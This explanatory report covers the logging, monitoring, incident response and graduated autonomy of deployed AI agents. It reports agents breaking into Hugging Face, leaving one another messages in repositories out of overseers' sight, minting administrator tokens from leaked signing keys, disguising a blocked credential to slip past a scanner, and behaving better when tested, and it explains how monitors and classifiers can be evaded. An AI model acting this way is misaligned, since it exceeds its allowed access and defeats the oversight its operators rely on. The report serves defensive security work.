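Logs can become a target. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agent systems attract attackers because they gather prompts, internal documents and API keys. A log that records content copies much of this into one place. OpenTelemetry warns that model inputs and outputs are likely to contain sensitive information, and that tool call arguments and results may too.

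Maiti found 12 API keys in one agent's start-up file. If that agent had displayed the file during a task, a full content log would have recorded all 12. Passwords and keys should never go into a log, even a well-protected one, because an investigator needs only a token's identifier to see which credential the agent used.

Personal data is harder to handle because an investigator sometimes needs it. A company can redact it, replace it with references or restrict who can read it.

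| Method | What the investigator sees | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The text, with names and numbers masked | The filter misses a detail, or removes one that matters |
| References | Which record the agent used, and which version | The source deletes that version, or the reference is itself revealing |
| Restricted access | The full text | Someone with access misuses it, or an attacker steals their account |

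Redaction keeps a conversation understandable, so it suits the support agent. But a filter that catches 99 per cent of addresses will still miss 100 in a log that contains 10,000. The filter should also replace the same customer's name with the same label every time. Otherwise, an investigator who sees 40 masked names can't tell whether the agent read about 40 people or one person 40 times.

References are better for the summariser because almost every line of a patient's history is sensitive, and a filter would either miss too much or leave little worth reading. But even a reference can reveal a good deal about a patient if it shows, for example, that a clinician in the cancer department opened their record. The hospital should therefore replace the patient's name with a number and limit who can look up which patient it refers to.

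Restricted access is the only one of these methods that preserves everything, so it is the best choice for the operations agent's full record. But it doesn't reduce how much data a successful attacker would get. Each time the log is read, a new entry should record the access and be stored where the reader can't alter it. If the company uses another AI agent to review logs, that agent and its provider also receive the content. OpenAI warns that such evaluation can leak data.

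Most companies will need a combination, such as the summariser's references and sealed store. Keeping the text apart from the main log also helps when the law requires the company to delete someone's data. If the hash chain covers the full text, deleting a name from an entry makes that entry impossible to verify. The company can instead put only a hash of the text in the chain, then delete the text itself.

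A hash can still reveal a short piece of data. A century has fewer than 40,000 possible dates of birth, so an attacker can hash them all and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing it prevents this, provided the company stores that value with the text and deletes both together.

### An auditing agent with wide access

Maiti's paper describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company whose subsidiaries serve hospital networks. One of the paper's main topics is HIPAA, the US health privacy law, whose security rule requires organisations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data.

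The company assigned another AI agent, called Tony, to check these agents. Tony could log in to all nine agents' servers. It looked for exposed credentials, unsafe file permissions and differences between the servers' security settings. On 11 March 2026 it found four high-severity problems, including the file with 12 API keys and two credential files that any program on the same machine could read. The company fixed all four that day through automated procedures.

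Tony's access also made it the most valuable target in the company's fleet, which Maiti calls the "audit agent paradox". An attacker who took control of Tony could enter every server and configure audit logs. The company's main protection was to record Tony's actions in Google Cloud's administrative logs, which Tony could not change or delete.

That protects only part of the record, because administrative logs cover changes to cloud resources, such as a new permission, but don't normally include commands run inside a server. Those commands need a separate log, which Tony may be able to alter if it stays on the server. A compromised Tony with permission to configure logs might also reduce what the company records in future, even though past entries are safe.

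The paper is a useful account of real deployment problems but weak evidence that the design works. Its only author, Maiti, works in the industry. The abstract describes a 90-day deployment, but the earliest server version dates from 3 February, less than two months before the paper came out in March. The abstract also presents the full security design as deployed, whereas a later section says the migration to it is still under way. According to Maiti's comparison of server versions, the first two had no audit logging. The third, dated 9 March, added records of network traffic, which can show where an agent connected but not who asked it to or why.

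Maiti suggests separating finding problems from fixing them, or using scanners that aren't agents. The second suggestion seems particularly good, because an ordinary program can check file permissions and search for keys. It needs only read access, and it has no model that a prompt injection in a scanned file could manipulate. An AI agent could then help interpret the findings without being able to log in to any of the servers.

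## Reviewing the logs and stopping an agent

The earliest of the three incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems happened in April 2026. Anthropic began reading the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests about three months later, on 23 July, and stopped all such tests the same day. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that for evaluations it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the fact. OpenAI likewise took weeks to find the Medicare intrusion in its own records. Logs read weeks or months later can help with repairs and apologies, but they can't help anyone stop an incident in progress.

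Many organisations can see little of what their agents do. *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), from the insider-risk software seller DTEX, reports a Ponemon Institute survey in which "nearly half" of organisations had minimal or no visibility into agent activity. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, an opinion piece by Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio, puts the share at 44 per cent and attributes the figure to a bulletin from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). That figure probably comes from the same survey, but DTEX gives 44 per cent as the share who expect malicious use of agents to increase data theft. Either both answers came to 44 per cent or somebody mixed them up, so "nearly half" is the safer figure.

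The DTEX survey finding may not apply to organisations in general, because all 354 surveyed had already suffered a material insider incident. The survey ended in September 2025. Only 19 per cent had deployed AI agents in daily workflows, so some of the rest may have had few agents to monitor.

### Three kinds of review

A fixed rule raises an alarm when an agent tries something the organisation has forbidden, such as opening the log server. It works within seconds, needs only the minimum record, and shows the responder exactly what happened. But it catches only actions that somebody thought to forbid beforehand. The best rules forbid actions that no legitimate task involves. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. A common tripwire is a fake password left where only a snooper would find it, so any attempt to use it deserves attention.

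Comparing an agent's activity with its usual behaviour can catch things nobody thought to forbid. OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in through an alert from a monitoring tool, which had detected unusual activity in identity and access calls. But unusual behaviour is often innocent. For example, a support agent will read far more records than normal on the day after a delivery firm goes bankrupt.

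Reading whole runs can reveal harm that no single step shows. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked a credential the model was trying to use, the model disguised the credential to get it through. Each step might look acceptable alone, but someone reading the run from the start could see what the steps were for.

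People are good at reviewing logs but slow. Another model can review every run, but the same tricks that work on the agent may work on it too, so it should have no tools beyond raising an alarm or pausing the run. It also needs a description of the task. For this reason, Anthropic asks the outside organisations that test its models to give their monitors the scope of the exercise. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Meghan Hollis of the research firm Gartner recommends "guardian agents" that combine AI-based checks with fixed ones, which at least leaves the fixed checks working if someone fools the model.

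The table suggests a mix for each of the four example agents. It is an illustration and follows no published standard.

| Agent (autonomy, data, actions) | Fixed rules | Usual behaviour | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation assistant (1, 1, 1) | Any attempt to write or to contact an outsider | Not worth the effort | After a complaint |
| Support agent (2, 3, 3) | Opening a record outside the ticket's grant | Records read per ticket; time staff take to approve a reply | Weekly sample, by a person |
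| Medical-record summariser (1, 4, 1) | Opening a record of someone who isn't the clinician's patient | Records opened per summary | Only with a stated reason |
| Operations agent (4, 3, 4) | Touching the log server; deleting without approval | Changes per fault; new network destinations | Every run by a model as it happens, and by a person next morning |

A highly autonomous agent needs review that can interrupt it, because nobody else is there to do so. When the data is highly sensitive, rules and counts are preferable because they can run without anyone reading a patient's history. When the actions are highly sensitive, any review may come too late, and the problem looks worse after the arithmetic below.

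### What is usual for an agent

Unusual activity is harder to spot in an agent's logs than in an employee's. An employee has working hours, a typing speed and a job that changes slowly, so a login at four in the morning from another country stands out. An agent may work at any hour, do a day's reading in a minute, and take a different route through the same task each time. Its owner may run two copies on Monday and thirty on Tuesday, and a new model can change its behavior overnight, making months of history useless for comparison.

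The traffic history used as a baseline may also contain misconduct. OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages in the package repository by mid-May, so a monitor with a baseline built from June's traffic could have classified such messages as normal.

Measuring behaviour against the task helps with some of this. The number of records the support agent reads per hour depends on how busy the day is, but the number it reads per ticket should stay close to one. A sensible baseline would cover one type of task and one version of the model, and restart when either changes. Until enough new history exists, the organisation has to rely more on fixed rules and on reading the logs. Copies of an agent doing similar work can also be compared with one another, though this doesn't help if the same poisoned document has misled all of them.

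### Telling an agent from an intruder

Suppose an alarm shows that the operations agent's credential was used to read a customer database. The agent could be repairing a fault or going wrong, or someone could have stolen the credential. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security firm AttackIQ says that an attacker working through an AI agent might not look very different from a company's own agent pushing against its guardrails. He suggests asking whether the access makes sense for the agent's role, and looking at what happened before and after it.

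If agents have separate identities and task grants, a responder can follow that advice with a few lookups. The registry and the platform show whether the agent is running, and on which machine. If the request came from another machine, the credential is probably stolen. The authorisation server shows whether an open grant covers the request. Earlier log entries show how the work began. A repair normally begins with a fault ticket, whereas an intruder usually has to gain a foothold or extra privileges first, for example by creating an administrator account. Baker calls such steps choke points, because blocking them prevents much of what would follow.

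These lookups can't rule out that an attacker has manipulated the agent, because a manipulated agent still runs on the right machine, under a valid grant, on work that began with a real ticket. The responder should stop it even though it passes these checks. Brian Golumbeck of the consultancy Optiv tells IT Brew that an organisation should kill an agent that tries to act outside its scope, or ask someone to decide whether to permit the action. Whether the culprit was a thief or a confused agent affects the investigation much more than the immediate response.

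Identifying an attacker is harder when it is another organisation's agent. Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI, a customer, got in touch the next day to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's package server. Neither company's logs had been enough to identify the attacker, but the two companies could do so by matching these few details.

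### Seven true alarms and 800 false ones

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 80,000 actions a day, of which 8 are harmful. A detector catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The daily totals are

true alarms = 0.9 × 8 = 7.2

false alarms = 0.01 × 79,992 ≈ 800

So fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The table compares this with a detector that wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent, and assumes that each alarm takes ten minutes to check. All the figures are invented.

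| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms a day | 7 | 7 |
| False alarms a day | 800 | 80 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 8% |
| Checking time a day | 135 hours | 15 hours |
| People needed, at eight hours each | 17 | 2 |

Few companies would employ 17 people to check alarms, and those people would probably do it badly, because someone who has dismissed a hundred alarms in a row expects the next one to be false. Anthropic found a related problem in its own training. Automated monitors had flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

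For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless actions. A stricter threshold can bring the false alarm rate closer to that, but usually makes the detector miss more harmful actions.

A second check is often a better way to reduce the number of alarms. If another model reviews the 807 alarms and keeps 90 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones, people receive about 6 true alarms and 40 false ones. The two checks together catch 81 per cent of harmful actions, compared with 90 per cent for the detector alone. This assumes that the second model's errors are independent of the detector's, which is optimistic if the two are similar.

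Judging whole tasks instead of single actions also reduces the number of false alarms. If each task takes 20 actions, 80,000 actions make up 4,000 tasks, and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of those tasks gives 40 false alarms. Each alarm would take longer to check, though, and it may be harder to keep the error rate at 1 per cent for a long task than for a single action.

None of this helps with the harmful actions the detector misses (0.8 a day, or about 290 a year), or with those that finish before anybody reads the alarm. If an action must never happen, the company needs a fixed limit that blocks it. The alarm can then report the blocked attempt, which people can investigate in the morning. Detection is better reserved for actions that are usually legitimate and that the company can undo.

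The same figures are a reason not to let every alarm stop an agent automatically. If the 800 false alarms each fell in a different task, they would interrupt a fifth of the day's work. Interrupting the support agent does little harm because it only delays a draft, but stopping the operations agent halfway through a repair could cause an outage. OpenAI advises limiting automated response to clearly bounded containment steps that people have approved in advance. People should decide how to handle serious or ambiguous incidents.

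### How AI companies watch their own agents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both described how they monitor the large numbers of agents they run internally. Anthropic was already reviewing its internal coding agents' work after the fact, and in August it extended these reviews to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. It also added a real-time classifier for tests and higher-risk training. In tests, if a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic modified the version used in training so that training would not reward the model for learning to evade the classifier.

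After a model designed to work for very long periods got around restrictions during limited internal use, OpenAI suspended access to it and built a new monitor. The monitor follows the whole run and can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of earlier cases of misconduct. The company says the new safeguards caught considerably more than before and missed only low-severity cases. In one missed case, which some companies would rate as more severe, a model logged into other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to log into machines belonging to other employees.

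The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt people less. Neither company's account includes a catch rate or a false-alarm rate, so an outsider can't do the arithmetic above for either system. Letting the user dismiss an alarm is also a weakness, because the user wants the job finished. For an agent with high data or action scores, someone other than the user should probably decide whether to dismiss it.

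Both companies had their worst incidents of the summer where they monitored agents less. Anthropic writes that its work on containing and monitoring internal agents did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The Hugging Face break-in also began in an evaluation. A company deploying agents can check for the same gap by comparing its inventory of agents with the list of those that someone reviews. Pilots and agents run by suppliers are the most likely to be missing from that list.

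### Stopping the run and revoking its credentials

Investigators have more time to respond to human insiders than to agents. Organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, according to DTEX, but an agent can do its damage in minutes, so its owner has to plan the response beforehand.

Suppose an injected instruction in a fault ticket leads the operations agent to weaken the security settings on one production server after another. The agent has also started a sub-agent to help. An alarm goes off, and the on-call engineer decides to act.

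She first stops the run by ending the agent's process and suspending the night schedule, which might otherwise start a new copy. She may also need to stop every copy that has read the same ticket, and doing this one machine at a time would be slow. After July, OpenAI began building tools that let responders halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task. A smaller company can get the same benefit from a single command that stops all copies of a named agent, provided the command doesn't go through the agent's own harness.

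Next she revokes the agent's credentials by cancelling the task grant and blocking the agent's workload identity, so that the authorisation server issues no more tokens. If she knows only one tool or task is affected, she can revoke access for that tool or task alone and let other work continue.

OpenAI treats ending an agent's process and revoking its credentials as separate operations because neither achieves the other. Ending the process doesn't cancel a token the agent has already obtained, and a sub-agent or a thief with a copy can keep using it. After the credentials are revoked, a running agent can still delete files on its own machine, and the cloud provider may still be carrying out a request it accepted a minute ago. An engineer who does only one may believe the incident is over while settings keep changing.

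### Containing what remains, and repairing it

The engineer then looks for everything that can still act. She follows the chain of grants in the log to the sub-agent, stops it and revokes its access in the same way. Tokens already issued may still work, so she has the access gateway or the servers refuse them. She also looks for new accounts, scheduled jobs and messages the agent may have left for other agents.

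OpenAI's July response shows how much responders may have to shut down, and that they can miss something. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders shut down six running containers that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, teams had reported that every workload using that family of research models was shut down. Six days later, someone found another version of the model still running.

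An agent that has obtained the key used to sign tokens can make new ones, so cancelling its existing tokens isn't enough. On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a shared cache and used it to make a new administrator token. Responders who suspect an agent has read a signing key have to replace the key, even though this interrupts everything that depends on it.

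A full list of what changed is worth making only once the agent has been stopped, because an active agent would keep adding to it. OpenAI's guide bases an incident's severity on what changed, what is still active and whether other deployments are exposed. For the operations agent, the engineer can compare each server's saved settings with its current ones. She also has to find out whether any data left the company, since weakened security settings may have let somebody else in.

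To repair the damage, the company first preserves the evidence and then restores the settings from the saved copies. If the agent had administrator control of a machine, rebuilding the machine is safer than trying to remove everything the agent might have left. OpenAI rebuilt its entire compromised cluster. The company can replace an exposed password, but some harm can't be repaired. If the agent disclosed a customer's address, the company can only tell the customer and try to limit the consequences.

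Before the agent runs again, someone has to remove the cause, in this case by changing how the agent handles text in fault tickets. OpenAI recommends writing down in advance what is required to resume. Its own experience supports this, since agents set up a new message board one day after the company restarted its tests in July.

### Timing a drill

OpenAI's guide advises running response drills before giving an agent broad autonomy. It suggests including a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. A drill for the operations agent could use test servers that look like production ones and a planted ticket that triggers harmless changes. The times below are invented.

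| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:00 | The agent makes the first planted change |
| 03:02 | The alarm goes off |
| 03:11 | The on-call engineer opens it |
| 03:15 | She stops the run |
| 03:16 | She cancels the task grant |
| 03:28 | The last server refuses the agent's old token |
| 04:40 | The list of changes is complete |
| 05:30 | The servers have their old settings back |

The most important measurement is the 28 minutes from the first harmful change until nothing could act with the agent's authority. A team that timed only the stop would have recorded 15 minutes. To find the later time, somebody has to keep testing the old token at each service until all of them reject it. The engineer took nine minutes to open the alarm, and for the last 12 minutes the token still worked even though its grant had been cancelled. The company could therefore gain more from shorter-lived tokens or a block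 at the gateway than from a better detector.

If the agent in the drill changes one server a minute, its cap of ten servers a night stops it after the change at 03:09, two minutes before anybody looks at the alarm.

Besides recording times, the drill can show whether anyone other than the agent's owner knows how to stop it, which is among its most useful results. To test this, the drill should take place at night, without warning, while the owner is on holiday. Ben Beath of the Microsoft services partner Avanade tells IT Brew that no agent should go live without a named person to contact if it breaks, and that often nobody can really say who that person is.

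The drill should also test judgement by giving the engineer an alarm that might have an innocent cause. OpenAI's responders misjudged a similar case on 27 June, when they let the evaluation continue after seeing that its agents were using the package repository as a message board. One remedy is to let whoever is on call stop any agent without asking permission, but require a second person's agreement to let a suspicious run continue.

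## Deciding when to widen an agent's access

The customer service manager wants the support agent to answer complaints about late deliveries without waiting for staff approval. Staff rarely change the agent's drafts on this subject, and a customer who writes on Friday night gets no answer until Monday. The company's decision depends partly on whose advice it follows.

### The dispute over low-risk tasks

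The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and the support agent already exceeds that limit because it reads confidential customer records. But they also recommend graduated autonomy, in which an agent's access grows in phases and continuous evaluation is used to decide when to expand its scope or roll it back.

This advice can be reconciled in two ways. On a strict reading, an agent can gain independence only within low-risk work, so it might need fewer approvals to tidy a test server but would never touch customer records. On a looser reading, low-risk work is only where an agent starts. The agencies' conclusion supports the looser reading, because there they tell organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and link their caution to security practices, evaluations and standards that are still immature. The Australian Signals Directorate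 (2026) also supported this reading in a separate statement in July, after the Hugging Face break-in, when it advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding autonomy, privileges and scope. A company that gives an agent sensitive work can cite that statement but can't claim that all six agencies approve.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies are cautious mainly because they doubt that anyone can yet test an agent well enough. They say evaluations may be sensitive to minor changes in meaning, vary by scenario and only partly capture real conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". If that is right, a company can't get the evidence needed to trust an agent with sensitive work.

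OpenAI suggests starting with a narrow purpose and considering wider capabilities as teams gain evidence that the limits are effective. Evidence about limits is much easier to get than evidence about an agent's conduct. A tester can try to send a reply to a forbidden address through the mail system and check whether the message is blocked. This answers much of the agencies' objection, but only for harms that a fixed limit can block, such as a reply to a stranger, and not for those that take judgment to detect, such as an apology that promises too much.

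Neither side bears all the consequences of its advice. OpenAI earns money when companies use agents for more tasks, and the agencies lose nothing when a customer has to wait until Monday.

No organisation that deploys agents appears to have said publicly whether it follows the low-risk rule. Most published responses come from journalists, lawyers and analysts. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarised the advice as using agents only where strictly necessary. Mondaq's legal update, *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, described it as incremental adoption, which companies should weigh against business priorities and their tolerance for risk. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?* retold it for small firms in October as advice to start small and widen access as trust builds. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful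 Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* mapped it onto the analyst firm's own control framework.

Both readings require someone to decide which tasks are low-risk. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, has a framework for finding the safest defensive tasks to automate. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that these often involve advising a person rather than acting on systems. By that test, drafting a reply is low-risk but sending it is not. However, the centre's Dave Chismon says more research is needed to prove that "low risk" actions really are low-risk.

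### How autonomy grows in use

Users often give agents more autonomy without any formal decision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, automatically approved every action in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

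Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have just been changing a setting they disliked.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions now start with permission checks bypassed. February's figure measured something different, so the two don't show a trend. The company also announced that a classifier that blocks actions it flags as dangerous would replace most approval prompts by default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it said it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. Many users will therefore give their agents more autonomy by keeping the default setting.

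Anthropic justifies the change partly with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the approval prompts. The testers blocked it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Simon Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant approvals. But he notes that it missed 11 per cent of the commands, and he worries more about prompt injection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

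These results may not apply to customer service, because programmers can test code before they release it, but nobody can recall an email after a customer has read it. In the February study, Anthropic used a model to classify nearly a million tool calls, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The study's example of an irreversible action was sending an email to a customer, which the manager wants the support agent to do.

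A company that wants to decide deliberately when to widen an agent's access has to stop individual users from deciding for themselves. In Claude Code, for example, administrators can set the default for the whole organisation or turn the automatic mode off.

### The manager's request, step by step

OpenAI recommends an "expansion gate", a set of conditions to meet before expanding an agent's reach. The steps below build on that idea, but their details are invented.

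1. The manager writes down exactly what new authority the agent would get. It could send one email per open ticket, about a late delivery, to the address on the customer's record. It could not offer refunds or answer other complaints.
2. The security team lists the harm this makes possible. The agent might promise compensation that the company doesn't pay, or follow a malicious instruction in a complaint and disclose somebody's details. Staff approval is the main safeguard against both, so something has to replace it.
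3. Testers try to break the replacement limits. They plant instructions in test tickets and try to make the mail system use a second address. They also check that responders can stop the agent and revoke its access.
4. Somebody who didn't build the system picks several test replies and tries to reconstruct them from the logs. If she can't tell what the agent read and which rule let the reply go out, the agent keeps drafting until the logs improve.
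5. The head of security approves or refuses the request. The manager shouldn't decide alone, because she benefits from faster replies and may underestimate the risk. No agent takes part in the decision.
6. The approval includes an expiry date and a list of events that would end it sooner. OpenAI prefers time-limited grants to permanent increases in authority.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the agent writes 300 replies in a trial and none is harmful. If the true rate of harmful replies is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

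(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent

The statistical rule of three estimates the highest plausible failure rate by dividing 3 by the number of clean runs. Given the agent's record, as many as 1 in 100 replies could still be harmful, which would be one a day at 100 replies a day. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs, or 300 days, and the company would probably change the model before then.

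Even the 1 per cent bound holds only if staff would have noticed every harmful reply. If they caught only 13.6 per cent of them, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the true rate could be about 7 per cent. A company should therefore have someone check the trial replies more carefully than staff check ordinary drafts.

The runs also have to be independent. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its latest models with the classifier on. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate of about 0.4 per cent. But the testers tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and repeated attempts at one scenario may fail for the same reason. Counting each scenario once gives a bound of about 4 per cent. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, and an attacker who studied the newer ones might do better.

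The bound applies only to the conditions of the trial. A record built in March is weak evidence about December, when the complaints are different and angrier. A new tool gives the agent new ways to do harm, and a new model may respond differently to the same ticket. After any such change, the company should restart the count from zero, though the old runs may still be useful background. An ordinary trial also provides almost no evidence about manipulation if nobody attacked the agent during it, so the company needs to count attack tests separately.

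The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may behave better when it is being tested. If it does, 300 clean tests show only how it behaves in tests, and running 3,000 would not fix this. The agencies suggest varying the test conditions, including the timing and whether other agents are present. The company can also have the agent write replies to live tickets as if it could send them, while staff still decide what goes out. This makes the trial harder for the agent to distinguish from real work, though it could still behave differently once it can send replies itself.

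### From drafting to sending

The support agent shouldn't lose its approver while its access stays the same. The table shows a safer two-stage change, using the illustrative ratings and logging scheme from earlier sections.

| | Now | Trial | After the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending | Only after staff approval | Late-delivery replies in office hours, after a 15-minute delay | Late-delivery replies at any hour |
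| Autonomy, data, actions | 2, 3, 3 | 3, 2, 3 | 4, 2, 3 |
| Data it can read | The customer's record | The ticket and the order's delivery status | As in the trial |
| Limits on sending | Staff approval | Address on record; 20 replies in any hour | As in the trial |
| Trace and review | Approvals; weekly sample | Every step; daily review | Every step; immediate alerts; review by next morning |

The trial scores 3 for autonomy because the 15-minute delay gives staff time to stop a bad reply. Dynamic Business reports similar guidance from Australia's National AI Centre, which considers a simple daytime chatbot low-risk as long as staff are there to watch it, but riskier once it works day and night unsupervised and handles harder enquiries.

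The data score falls because the agent no longer needs the customer's full record. A strict rater might leave it at 3 because customers sometimes put sensitive details in their complaints. The company should keep masking the logged text for the same reason. The action score stays at 3 because a wrong reply still affects a customer.

The company should set up the sending agent as a separate agent with its own identity. The original agent still needs fuller records to draft replies to other complaints, and a single agent that could read those records and send emails on its own would score 4, 3, 3.

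Free text remains the hardest part to limit. The sending agent could choose from paragraphs that staff have approved, then fill in the order number and delivery date. The mail system can compare both with the order database, which would provide the independent check that OpenAI wants before an agent contacts customers. This would prevent the agent from inventing a refund, though replies would be less personal.

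More logging would not be an adequate substitute for these limits. Suppose the company instead let the agent read every record and email any customer, and logged everything it did, including the full text of each email. An injected instruction makes the agent send 20 emails a minute containing other people's details, and responders take 28 minutes to contain it, as in the operations agent's drill. By then the agent has sent 560 emails. The company can use the log to identify the people affected, but it can't recall the emails, and the log is now another copy of the leaked details. With the limits in the table, the agent could have sent at most 20 replies in that time and could not have read other customers' records.

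### Taking access back

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This suits the sending agent because it can go back to drafting, so a false alarm only delays some replies. The mail system could withdraw the agent's right to send after any attempt to use another address, or whenever the agent's model or tools change. Anyone on call should also be able to withdraw that right without the manager's consent. Restoring it should require a new approval, after someone has found and fixed the cause.

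Even if nothing goes wrong, the permission expires, perhaps after 30 days. The approver then checks what the agent used and whether it caused harm. If the agent never sent a reply at night, the company can remove that permission without disrupting anyone's work.

The company also has to keep enough staff to take over. Reviewing 100 drafts a day at six minutes each takes ten hours. If the manager has moved the reviewers to other work, returning the agent to drafting will create a backlog, and she will be under pressure to let it send again before anyone has fixed the problem.
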